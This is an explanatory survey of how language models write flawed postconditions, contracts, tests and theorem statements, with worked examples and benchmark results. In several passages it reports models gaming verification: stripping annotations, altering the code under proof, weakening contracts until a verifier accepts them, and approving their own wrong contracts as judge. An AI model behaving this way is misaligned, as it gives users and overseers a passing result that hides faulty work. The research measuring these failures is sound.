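# Errors in specifications, postconditions and tests generated by language models

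## What it means for a specification, a test or a theorem statement to be wrong

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough that a machine can check the program against it. Programmers have long written specifications by hand, mostly as tests and more rarely as formal contracts that a proof tool can use. Mathematicians do something similar when they state a theorem in a formal language before proving it there. Since about 2023, people have been using large language models to write specifications and theorem statements, and researchers have been measuring how often the results fail to match what the user meant.

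The measurements matter because models now write much of the code as well. If a model also writes the checks, a misunderstanding about what the user wanted can end up in them, and a passing result will then hide it. Having a model write the checks might remove such errors, or it might only move them into the checks, where someone still has to find them.

### Postconditions, unit tests and theorem statements

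A postcondition is a condition that must hold of a function's result whenever the function finishes. It usually relates the output to the input. For example, squaring the result of a square-root routine must give back the input, to within rounding. A precondition restricts the inputs, so the square-root routine need not guarantee anything for negative numbers. Together, the precondition and postcondition form a contract. A program can check its contract while it runs, on the inputs it receives. A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification, can instead check the contract for every input the precondition allows, without running the code. OpenJML does this for Java, Frama-C for C and Verus for Rust.

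A unit test calls a function on one chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. The test oracle, usually an assertion, is the part that defines the correct result. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, places tests at the partial end of a spectrum of formal specifications. On this view, a single test is a specification that covers one input.

A formal theorem statement is a mathematical claim written in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Autoformalization is machine translation from ordinary mathematical prose into such a language.

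### What a passing check certifies

A passing check shows that two formal objects agree, such as code and its contract or a proof and its theorem statement, but not that either matches what the user had in mind. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) give the extreme case for Java, a contract whose only postcondition is `ensures true`. Any verifier will accept it, but it places no constraint on the result. The same limit applies when a model generates a C program along with its contract. According to *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), Frama-C's proof shows that the code satisfies the generated contract, but doesn't establish whether the contract captures the whole requirement. Lean proofs have this limit too. Even the strictest procedure in *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, assumes that the theorem statement contains no mistakes,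 although the procedure is meant for proofs that may be actively deceptive.

A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people check that a theorem statement is right. On November 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Machines can do these checks, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines. The fourth ground was that Mathlib's statement is the right one, and for this the communities relied on careful vetting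 by experts in Lean and number theory.

The four criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, Xena counted 290 results that came with Lean code and found that, for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been an open question in commutative algebra since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena called impressive in its own right. A reader who knew only that the file passes Lean's checker could easily mistake it for a proof of the conjecture.

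### A function that removes repeated numbers

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2024) uses a much smaller example, which can be checked by hand. It comes from HumanEval, a collection of Python exercises. A function receives a list of integers and should drop every number that occurs more than once. Given [1,2,3,2,4], it should remove both 2s and return [1,3,4]. An earlier version of the paper, *Formalizing Natural Language Intent into Program Specifications via Large Language Models* (2023), prints the function's full comment: "From a list of integers, remove all elements that occur more than once", followed by a request to keep the remaining elements in order.

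Endres and colleagues call the comment ambiguous because a reader may think that one copy of each repeated number should stay. The wording arguably favours the intended meaning, but the other reading is also natural. Lahiri reports that a model asked to remove duplicates typically answers with `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps the first copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. A third reading is to keep the last copy, as the Lisp function of that name does. Its manual page, *Remove-duplicates*, gives (1 3 2 4) for the same list.

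GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote two postconditions, in which `numbers` is the input and `return_list` the output. One of them, the length postcondition for short, is this:

```python
assert len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))
```

The length postcondition compares the number of distinct values in the input and the output, because `set` removes repetitions. The example list has four distinct values and the intended output has three, so the postcondition rejects the right answer. It accepts [1,2,3,4], but it also accepts the unchanged input and even [7,8,9,10], because it doesn't check which values are in the output. It therefore doesn't fully specify even the reading it seems to rest on. It rejects the right answer whenever the input contains a repeated number, since the intended output then has fewer distinct values, and these are the only inputs the function is meant to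 change.

GPT-4's other attempt, the count postcondition, is about individual numbers:

```python
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)
```

The count postcondition requires each number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. The output [1,3,4] passes, and [1,2,3,4] fails because the input contains 2 twice. Endres and colleagues describe this as the postcondition that matches the programmer's intent, and it does distinguish the two readings. However, it is incomplete as a full specification because it also accepts [1] and the empty list. The empty list passes because it has no members that could violate the condition, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the postcondition on every input.

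Lahiri gives a fuller version, which amounts to adding one more assertion:

```python
assert all(i in return_list for i in numbers if numbers.count(i) == 1)
```

Every number that occurs once in the input must now appear in the output, which rules out [] and [1]. But [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] still pass, although the HumanEval comment specifies the original order.

| Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | Length postcondition | Count postcondition | Count postcondition with the added assertion |
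|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] (intended) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [1,2,3,4] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2,3,2,4] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [] | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [1] | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [4,3,1] | rejects | accepts | accepts |

An exact postcondition is not hard to write:

```python
assert return_list == [i for i in numbers if numbers.count(i) == 1]
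```

For each input this accepts only the intended output, but it is also very nearly the function itself. Replacing `assert return_list ==` with `return` would produce a working implementation. Because such a check repeats the program, someone who misreads the comment when writing the program will probably misread it when writing the check too. Endres and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prompt that asked for some aspect of the function "without implementing the function". They also noticed that re-implementations seemed to become more common when they showed the model a reference program that they took to be correct. The problem is less serious for some functions, such as sorting, where the specification need only ask for the same elements in ascending order and is much simpler than any sorting algorithm.

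Tests can carry the misreading too. A model that wants to keep one copy of each number might write:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]
```

The oracle in this test is the list on the right, and it is wrong. A correct program fails the test, and the `dict.fromkeys` program passes it. A developer or coding agent who trusts the test may then change correct code to make it pass. If the list were [1,3,4], the test would be accurate but would still check very little, since a function that returned [1,3,4] for every input would pass.

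In Lean, the count postcondition becomes a theorem about the function:

```lean
theorem occurs_once (l : List Int) :
    ∀ x ∈ removeDuplicates l, l.count x = 1
```

If `removeDuplicates` always returned the empty list, this theorem would be true and its proof trivial. The checker would be right to accept it.

### Too weak, too strong and misled

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) treats both the user's intention and the specification as relations between inputs and outputs. The intended relation, R, contains every pair (x, y) for which y is an acceptable output for the input x. The specification's relation, S, contains every pair that the specification accepts. The specification is faithful when S = R. It is too weak when S contains pairs outside R, so wrong code can pass. It is too strong when R contains pairs outside S, so correct code can fail.

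For x = [1,2,3,2,4], the count postcondition accepts (x, []), which lies outside R, so it is too weak. It is never too strong, because the intended output contains only numbers that occur once. The length postcondition accepts (x, [1,2,3,4]) and rejects (x, [1,3,4]), so it is both too weak and too strong. The two faults are therefore separate, and fixing one can leave the other in place. The test with the wrong oracle also has both faults.

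The terms "too weak" and "too strong" also apply, somewhat loosely, to theorem statements. A statement that is too weak can have a proof while the claim the mathematician cared about is still open or false. The theorem in the Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is too weak in this way if one reads it as the conjecture. A statement that is too strong may have no proof even though the intended claim is true.

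Preconditions need more care because they affect code in the opposite way to postconditions. Suppose the contract for the duplicate-removing function had the precondition that no number occurs twice in the input. S would then lose every pair whose input contains a repetition, which makes the specification too strong. No correct implementation would fail, but the verifier would skip every input with a repetition, so a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy even the exact postcondition. A precondition that is too weak can make the verifier reject correct code. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with binary search, which works only on sorted arrays. Their faulty precondition checks the array's length but not whether it is sorted, so the verifier would reject a correct search routine for failing on unsorted arrays.

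A contract can have both kinds of fault. Misu and colleagues give an example that a model wrote for `changeCase`, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition allows only characters between "A" and "z", which excludes "+" and "~", although the method handles both correctly. The postcondition covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be a capital letter, so a method that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. OpenJML verifies the contract without an error. Repairing the contract requires a looser precondition and a stricter postcondition.

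Another kind of error arises when the model can see the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a C program that might not meet it, and asked for a contract. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful contract. For cases where it passes, Wang and colleagues distinguish contracts that are too weak to expose the bug from misled ones, which describe the faulty program's behavior instead of the required behavior.

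Suppose, for instance, that a model reads the HumanEval comment next to the `dict.fromkeys` program and writes:

```python
assert return_list == list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The program satisfies this postcondition on every input, and the postcondition is not vague. In terms of sets, it is both too weak and too strong. The word "misled" also indicates where the error came from. GPT-4's length postcondition also accepts [1,2,3,4], but it was not misled in this sense. On these exercises, Endres and colleagues gave the model only the comment, or the comment and a correct program, so the error came from misreading the English.

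### Sound, complete and correct

Researchers do not share a vocabulary for these errors, and some of their terms conflict. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound when everything it accepts is acceptable (S ⊆ R) and complete when it accepts everything acceptable (R ⊆ S). In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri reverses the terms, calling a specification sound when it does not reject valid behaviour and complete when it rejects incorrect behaviour. The empty postcondition `true`, which accepts everything, is therefore complete but unsound in *Verus-SpecGym* and sound but incomplete in *Intent Formalization*. The difference seems to arise because Agarwal and colleagues treat a specification as a description of permitted behaviour, while Lahiri treats it as a way to detect bad code.

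Papers also define "correct" differently. Endres and colleagues, who study the task of turning comments into postconditions, which they call nl2postcond, call a postcondition "test-set correct" if the reference program's output satisfies it on every test input. The postcondition `true` meets this definition because every output satisfies it. Wang and colleagues label a contract for a faulty program "correct" when the contract describes the requirement accurately and the program fails verification against it.

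The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid the clash, and the table gives their equivalents. "Mutant" means a faulty variant of the program in the nl2postcond row and an altered output value in *Spec-Harness*.

| Work | Term for "not too strong" | Term for "not too weak" |
|---|---|---|
| nl2postcond (Endres and colleagues) | test-set correct: the reference program passes on every test input | bug-complete: every mutant fails on at least one test input |
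| *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal and colleagues) | complete | sound |
| *Spec-Harness* (Misu and colleagues) | correctness: accepts valid inputs and right outputs | completeness: rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
| *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri) | sound | complete |

In practice nobody can compute these properties exactly, because nobody has R written down. Lahiri points out that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right. Researchers therefore substitute something they can run, such as a reference program, a set of test cases or a collection of mutants, and each substitute has gaps. For example, a postcondition counts as bug-complete once it catches every mutant in the collection. Suppose that each mutant, on at least one test input, either keeps a number it should remove or removes one it should keep. The count postcondition with Lahiri's added assertion would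 then count as bug-complete but still accept [4,3,1].

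## Postconditions and contracts scored against programs and test cases

The most direct way to measure how often models write faulty specifications is to use tasks whose right and wrong results are already known. Researchers give a model an English description of the task and run the specification it writes on those results. Studies differ in where they get the wrong results and how they determine what a specification accepts, and both choices greatly affect the scores.

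### Correct postconditions and strong ones

Endres and colleagues established this approach with nl2postcond, first released in 2023. They used EvalPlus, a version of the 164 HumanEval exercises with far more tests, about 775 per exercise. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model StarChat each wrote ten postconditions per exercise for each of four prompts, 19,680 in all. Two prompts asked for a postcondition covering everything the function should do, and two asked for a simple one covering a single aspect. Only one prompt of each kind included the reference program.

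To summarise ten attempts at an exercise, Endres and colleagues used accept@k, the probability that k postconditions drawn at random from the ten include at least one that the reference program passes on every test. If c of the ten are correct in this sense, then

accept@k = 1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With three correct postconditions out of ten, accept@1 is 0.30 and accept@5 is about 0.92. The published figures are averages over the exercises. Accept@1 is the relevant figure for a user who takes whatever the model writes first. Accept@10 assumes a user who can pick out a correct postcondition from ten, which takes some other way of knowing what is correct.

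Since even `true` counts as correct, the study needed a measure of strength as well. The bug-completeness score is the fraction of faulty programs that a correct postcondition catches:

score = (mutants that violate the postcondition on at least one test input) / (all mutants)

Mutation testing traditionally makes mutants by changing an operator or two in a working program. Endres and colleagues sampled their mutants from a model instead, because they thought real mistakes look different. GPT-3.5 wrote 200 solutions to each exercise, and they kept the ones that failed a test, which they call natural bugs. They then asked it for 200 more solutions, each with a deliberate error. After removing mutants that failed the same tests as another, they had between 4 and 233 mutants per exercise, with a median of 55.

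These are GPT-4's results when it saw only the English comment:

| Measure | Asked for a full postcondition | Asked for a simple one |
|---|---|---|
| accept@1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| accept@10 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Average bug-completeness score, all mutants | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Average bug-completeness score, natural bugs only | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Exercises where at least one postcondition caught every mutant | 61.6% | 26.2% |

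Simple postconditions were correct more often than full ones but caught only about half the mutants. The scores in the third and fourth rows cover only correct postconditions, so the 0.85 for full postconditions excludes the 37% that failed on the reference program and overstates how well full postconditions did overall.

In one exercise, the function should replace spaces with underscores, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a single hyphen. When prompted for a full postcondition, GPT-4 wrote a long assertion with a regular expression meant to describe every permitted output, but the assertion was wrong. When prompted for a simple one, it required only that the output contain no spaces. Every correct output meets that condition, but a wrong one can too, such as an empty string.

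Endres and colleagues also sorted 900 of GPT-4's simple postconditions by hand. The most common element was a type check such as `isinstance(return_val, int)`, which appeared in 47% of them. Postconditions with a type check caught 14% of natural bugs on average. Arithmetic equalities, such as a requirement that the first element be twice the input, appeared in 17.5% of the postconditions and caught 82% of the bugs on average. The different kinds were correct about equally often, so measuring correctness alone would have rated type checks about as highly as equalities. Type checks may have caught few bugs partly because the exercises state the types, so programs written from them seldom return the wrong one.

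All three models have long been superseded, so the figures don't show what current models can do. Researchers still score specifications in both directions.

### Bugs in real Java projects

The exercises are small and self-contained, so Endres and colleagues repeated the test on Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from open-source Java projects. For each bug, it includes the faulty code, the repaired code and tests that distinguish the two. The team used 525 bugs, whose repairs had changed 840 methods, and asked GPT-4 and StarChat for ten simple postconditions per method. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the repaired method satisfied it on every test and the faulty method violated it on at least one.

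Across both versions of the prompt, the two models together caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or 12%. GPT-4 did best when it saw the faulty method as well as the comments, catching 47 bugs, compared with 35 from the comments alone. However, showing a model code that may be wrong also carries a risk, which Wang and colleagues studied.

One of the bugs was in Apache Commons CLI, a library for command-line programs. A method that wraps help text to a given width did not allow for the indentation, so every line after the first could be too long. The method's comment describes the width as the number of characters to display per line. GPT-4, without seeing the code, turned this description into a check that no line is longer than the width, and the faulty method fails that check.

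False alarms were common, though. In GPT-4's best setting, 73% of its postconditions compiled, but only 39% both compiled and held for the repaired method, so nearly half of those that compiled failed on correct code. Endres and colleagues could discard these because they had the repaired method. A developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have it, and would need to check each alarm to find the few that revealed a real bug.

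### Contest problems and the inputs that break programs

Verus-SpecGym (Agarwal and colleagues, May 2026) sets a harder task. An agent must write a whole contract for Verus, with a precondition and a postcondition that are each neither too weak nor too strong. The 581 problems come from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agent can run Verus any number of times and read the documentation and the evaluator's source code. It has 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

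Verus treats a specification as a logical formula to reason about, and normally nobody can run one on an example. The evaluator first asks Verus to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a given test case. If Verus can do neither, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. Agarwal and colleagues had to extend an existing Verus feature to make this work for most specifications. In return they needed no expert-written contracts to compare against, only test cases, of which there are four kinds:

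| Test case | A faithful contract | A wrong verdict means | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accepts it | the precondition is too strong | 80 |
| Invalid input | rejects it | the precondition is too weak | 21 |
| Valid input with a right output | accepts the pair | the postcondition is too strong | 78 |
| Valid input with a wrong output | rejects the pair | the postcondition is too weak | 55 |

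The contests' official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks". On Codeforces, once a program has passed the official tests, another competitor may propose an input designed to break it. If the site finds that the input violates the problem's rules, the benchmark gains an invalid input. Otherwise the site runs the program on the input, and the benchmark records the output as correct or wrong according to the site's verdict. These wrong outputs come from programs that passed the official tests, so they tend to be wrong in subtle ways.

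A contract passes only if it gives the right verdict on every test case. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passing contracts for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. These figures describe the first half of 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the leading ones.

Some failures are harmless, because a contract that doesn't compile can't mislead anyone. Compilation errors account for much of the open models' low scores. GPT-5.3-Codex failed on 245 problems, and on 54 of them its contract didn't compile. The other 191 contracts, about a third of all those it wrote, compiled but were wrong.

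Agarwal and colleagues took 187 of the problems on which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty contract and asked it for an ordinary Python solution. It solved 153 of them (82%), so misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of the faulty contracts. The model's contracts also varied from run to run. Its overall score stayed between 55.9% and 57.8% across three full runs, but it succeeded in all three on only 34.8% of the problems and in at least one on 75.6%.

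Agarwal and colleagues found three faults that kept recurring, and they print examples of each.

One problem gives *n* rectangles and asks for a point that lies in at least *n* − 1 of them, with a guarantee that such a point exists. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that check each rectangle's coordinates but omit this guarantee. A hack exposed the omission with three rectangles placed one above another with gaps between them. No point lies in two of those rectangles, so with a faithful postcondition a verifier would reject even correct programs, as in the binary-search example.

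**A postcondition that accepts wrong answers.** Another problem asks for the whole numbers in a range to be paired off so that no pair has a common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote this condition for a pair:

```rust
(p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0)
```

For the task of splitting a range of integers into pairs with no common factor, the contract requires that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. Every correct pair meets this condition, but so does (3, 6), whose numbers share the factor 3. For the range 3 to 6, the contract therefore accepts the wrong answer (4, 5) and (3, 6), where a correct answer would be (3, 4) and (5, 6).

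In a third problem, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle, making the squared perimeter divided by the area as small as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function that compares two rectangles by this ratio but never used it. Its postcondition checks only that the sticks are available and form a rectangle. On one list of sticks, it accepts a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a ratio of about 17.1, although the list also allows a 1 by 1 square, with a ratio of 16. Someone skimming the contract would see the helper function and might well assume that the postcondition uses it.

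The last example asks how many points with whole-number coordinates lie inside or on at least one of several circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's postcondition computes the count itself by cutting the circles into horizontal strips, sorting them, merging the overlaps and adding up the lengths. There is a bug somewhere in this procedure. For a circle of radius 2 around the origin and one of radius 1 around the point (1, 0), the postcondition rejects the right answer, 13. A postcondition that has to recompute the answer can have bugs like any other program. Claude Opus 4.6's postcondition counts column by column, which needs no merging, and it passed every test.

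### Scores fall as tests are added

Measured success depends heavily on which tests a study includes. If Agarwal and colleagues had used only cases that a contract should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. With invalid inputs and wrong outputs included, it scored 57.8%. The same additions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 82.4% to 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 58.7% to 51.1%. The agents saw only three sample tests per problem, all of which a contract should accept. Similarly, a developer who checked GPT-5.3-Codex's contracts on only a few working examples would have approved a faulty contract on nearly one problem in five.

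The number of tests matters too. Suppose a contract gives the wrong verdict on some of the *T* tests of one kind and the right verdict on *P* of them. A random selection of *k* tests then reveals a fault with probability

1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k)

A contract that fails 4 tests out of 80, for example, passes a random ten of them about 58% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues used this formula to work out what each model would have scored with fewer tests. With no tests, every contract passes. The scores drop steeply over the first few tests of each kind and level off after about 25 to 50. Right outputs keep exposing new failures the longest, up to about 75 tests for some models. The levelling off suggests that more tests of the same sort would change little, but the contracts may still have faults that neither the official tests nor the hacks reach.

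Endres and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale. When they scored GPT-4 with HumanEval's original tests instead of the larger EvalPlus set, 7% of its accept@10 successes were false. When they used the larger set and checked 900 postconditions by hand, they found wrong verdicts on only 1.1%.

An easier option is to ask a language model whether a specification is faithful. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own contracts, giving it the problem statement and a few tests. The judge approved 49 (26%) of the 191 contracts that compiled but were wrong, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. About one in seven of the 359 contracts it approved was therefore wrong, compared with more than one in three of all the contracts that compiled.

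### When a failed proof could mean two things

Verus-SpecGym relies on turning specifications into code and running them, which isn't possible for many formal specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies specifications for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A Rocq specification is a logical statement about an input and an output, so showing that it accepts even one test case requires a proof of the statement for those values. In the paper's framework, COINS, a language model writes the proofs and Rocq checks them.

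If the specification accepts the test case, the model's chance of finding a proof depends on how hard the proof is and how good the model is at finding proofs. If the specification rejects the test case, the chance is zero, because Rocq won't accept a proof of something false. A successful proof therefore shows that the specification accepts the test case, but a failed attempt could mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover was too weak. One needs a good prover to judge specifications and good specifications to judge a prover, which Yang and colleagues call the evaluation duality.

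Yang and colleagues held the specifications fixed while they compared provers. Researchers with years of experience in theorem proving wrote specifications for all 164 HumanEval exercises and reviewed each other's work, which took several person-weeks. Six language models then tried to prove that these specifications accept the correct outputs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, proving the first test case for 75.61% of the specifications and every test case for 30.49% (50 of 164). Yang and colleagues used it as the prover for the rest of the study.

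The same six models next wrote specifications of their own, from the English description and the reference program. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first here too:

| Stage | Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications that remained |
|---|---|
| Written | 164 |
| Compiled in Rocq | 128 |
| Proved to accept the first right output | 100 |
| Proved to accept every right output | 46 |
| Not proved to accept any wrong output | 46 |

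Its final score was 46 out of 164, or 28.05%. GPT-5 scored 15.24%, Claude 4.5 Opus 14.63% and DeepSeek-V3.1 1.22%.

Nearly three-quarters of Gemini's specifications were not proved correct, more likely because the prover failed than because the specifications were wrong. The experts' specifications reached only 30.49% with the same prover, and careful specialists are unlikely to have got 70% of theirs wrong on beginner-level exercises. Each exercise has about 756 right outputs on average, and each output needs its own proof. Even a prover that succeeded 99.9% of the time would complete all 756 proofs less than half the time, if its failures were independent. Yang and colleagues examined the failed proofs and found that Gemini wrote steps for goals that Rocq had already closed, tried to prove facts about reordered lists from scratch when the standard library has them, and ran out of memory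 on large numbers.

So 28.05% is best read as a lower bound. Forty-six of Gemini's specifications accept every correct output in the tests, and 36 failed because they didn't compile. The study doesn't show what happened with the other 82, some of which may well be faithful.

Others probably are not, since the study found real errors among specifications that compiled. One exercise asks for the longest string in a list, or the first such string if there is a tie. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a formula meant to require that the result's position be no later than that of any longest string, but the formula applies to every position where the result occurs. In the list ["a", "a"], the result occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the formula requires 1 to be no greater than 0. The specification therefore rejects the right answer, and a better prover would not fix that.

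The check for weak specifications is less convincing. Yang and colleagues made ten wrong outputs per exercise by introducing faults into the reference program. A specification fails the check only if the prover first judges that it accepts a wrong output and then proves it. No specification that reached this check failed it, for any of the six models. Yang and colleagues infer that specifications which accept all the right outputs are usually precise enough to exclude wrong ones. That may be true of exercises this simple, but the result would have been the same if the prover had overlooked weak specifications. They concede in their appendix that passing the check doesn't show that a specification rejects the wrong outputs.

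They also tried to separate the two sources of failure, specification and proof, by experiment. At first, each model wrote proofs about its own specifications. Swapping in the experts' specifications raised the success rate by 5.08 percentage points on average, and swapping in Gemini as the prover raised it by 3.05. Both therefore affect the score, and the prover will affect it even more in a benchmark that requires harder proofs. Yang and colleagues had this problem when they tried to prove model-written specifications equivalent to expert ones. For 29 exercises they had a specification of each kind that had passed the tests, but they fully proved equivalence for only 9. For three more they could prove only one direction, although they found by hand that these specifications were also equivalent.

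### The same exercises under a different scheme

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) used the same 164 exercises with a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, and reported 103 successes (63%). Part of this result is due to its method, which writes a specification from the top down. The model first states the overall condition in terms of named parts described only in English, then formalizes the parts one at a time. After each step, a solver checks whether the unfinished specification could still agree with three example results supplied by the user.

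In a contest problem about placing a bomb on a grid, the model might define a valid position by counting rows and columns from 0. One of the examples is a grid with a single cell, where the right answer is row 1, column 1. The specification can't accept that answer however the model writes the remaining parts, so Expecto sends the definition back for repair straight away. With the three examples, Expecto's successes rose from 93 to 103 on HumanEval, and from 40 to 59 on a set of 127 harder contest problems. nl2postcond's prompt for full postconditions succeeded on 86 HumanEval exercises and 24 of the contest problems, and its prompt for simple postconditions succeeded on 83 and 21.

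The rest of the gap between 63% and 28% comes from the scoring. Lee and Heo use a solver for the evaluation, so a specification doesn't fail just because a language model couldn't find a proof. They are also more lenient about weak specifications. They make wrong outputs by shuffling the right outputs among the inputs, and a specification passes if it rejects more than half of them. Some leeway is needed because a shuffled output can happen to be right, especially when the only possible answers are "YES" and "NO". But shuffled outputs are usually easy to reject, because they were answers to different inputs. GPT-4's count postcondition for removing repeated numbers would probably pass this test, even though it always accepts an empty list. Lee and Heo also varied the threshold. Expecto's score held up fairly well even when a specification had to reject every shuffled output, but the score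 for simple postconditions dropped sharply.

On Defects4J, where the wrong behaviour comes from real bugs, the numbers are much lower. Expecto produced a specification that accepted the passing tests and caught the bug for 42 of 501 methods. The nl2postcond prompts did so for 6 and 14 methods. Expecto's specification accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug for 401 methods.

### How far the results carry over

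Models seem to do much better when they have less to specify. *TLA+* is a language for describing systems, often with many processes running at once, as sequences of states. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked models to write whole TLA+ specifications, and the best model was correct 16% of the time. This rose to 26% when the prompt also gave the names that the specification should use, so part of the failure was probably a mismatch with what the grader expected. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that translates individual assertions by generating several candidates and choosing among them. It succeeded 89.7% of the time with one open model and 75.7% with another. The comparison is rough because the languages, models and scoring rules all differ, but a model has far fewer conditions to forget when it writes a single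 assertion.

Contest problems are also described unusually well. A Codeforces statement gives the permitted range of every number, states its guarantees and includes worked examples, and the site has programs that check whether inputs are valid and outputs are correct. Comments above methods in working codebases provide little of this. With the simple prompt and no code to look at, GPT-4's accept@1 was 0.77 on the exercises and 0.32 on the Java methods. About a third of its Java postconditions didn't compile, which explains some of the drop, but Endres and colleagues also suspect that the comments often left things out. Agarwal and colleagues likewise expect that specifications for real, multi-file software would expose weaknesses that their single-file problems don't.

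The other limitation is that the reference program and its tests stand in for what the user wants. When a description is ambiguous, as with the removal of repeated numbers, a benchmark counts the reading that the reference program implements as right and the other reading as the model's mistake. A benchmark can also accept a postcondition that is too strong, if the task allows several answers but the postcondition requires the one that the reference program always returns. Verus-SpecGym partly avoids this second problem because the programs that competitors attack sometimes produce correct outputs that differ from the official ones.

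Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference program, because a user who already had a correct program wouldn't be asking for one. The user can supply a few examples worked out by hand. The results from Lee and Heo suggest that even three are useful, and those from Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some should show what the program must not do.

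## Specifications that a verifier accepts but that say too little

The studies above tested specifications against correct and incorrect results. Many tools for generating contracts instead give a model a program, ask for a contract, and count a success when a verifier accepts the program with that contract. Several groups have since measured how much these accepted contracts require of the program.

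### Why `ensures true` always verifies

A verifier that checks a method M against a precondition P and a postcondition Q tries to prove this:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, M(x)) holds

If the postcondition Q is `true`, the statement holds whatever M returns, although the verifier may still have to show that M terminates or that it never reads past the end of an array. Omitting the postcondition has the same effect, because verifiers treat a missing one as `true`.

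The statement also holds if P is never true. The precondition `x > 0 && x < 0` permits no input, so even `ensures false` verifies. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls such a specification vacuous.

Most weak contracts lie between these extremes. Weakening the postcondition Q or strengthening the precondition P can turn a false statement into a true one but never the reverse, so a tool that keeps revising a contract until it verifies can succeed by weakening the contract. *From Natural Language to Verified C* describes repairs that weaken contracts until they no longer capture the intended behaviour.

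### Contracts with nothing in them

Misu and colleagues measured how common this is in Java, using 120 methods from the SpecGenBench benchmark and 662 from FormalBench. On each benchmark, they ran two classical tools, which use no language model, and six language models with eleven prompts each. These 136 runs produced 14,936 contracts that OpenJML accepted.

Of the accepted contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases the model returned the program without any annotations. With one prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a verification rate of 38.5% on FormalBench, but all 255 successes were programs without annotations. In 5.6% of cases the model changed the code, so the proof applied to a different program from the one the model was given.

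The omission of postconditions can come from the prompt rather than the model. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, for translation into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples for the HumanEval exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. The example in the system's prompt has no postcondition either. It gives the expected results as `expect` statements, which Dafny checks when the program runs but assumes to be true during the proof. The programs were mostly right (92.6% passed HumanEval's original tests), but the proofs did very little to show this.

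Requiring a postcondition helps only partly. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified part must have a postcondition that mentions a condition from a separately written specification. This check is quick, but it can't detect when the mentioned condition is itself too weak. In their example, a method should return the largest number in a list, but the condition `MaxCorrect` only requires the result to be at least 0, so a method that returns 0 for [5,3,7] passes.

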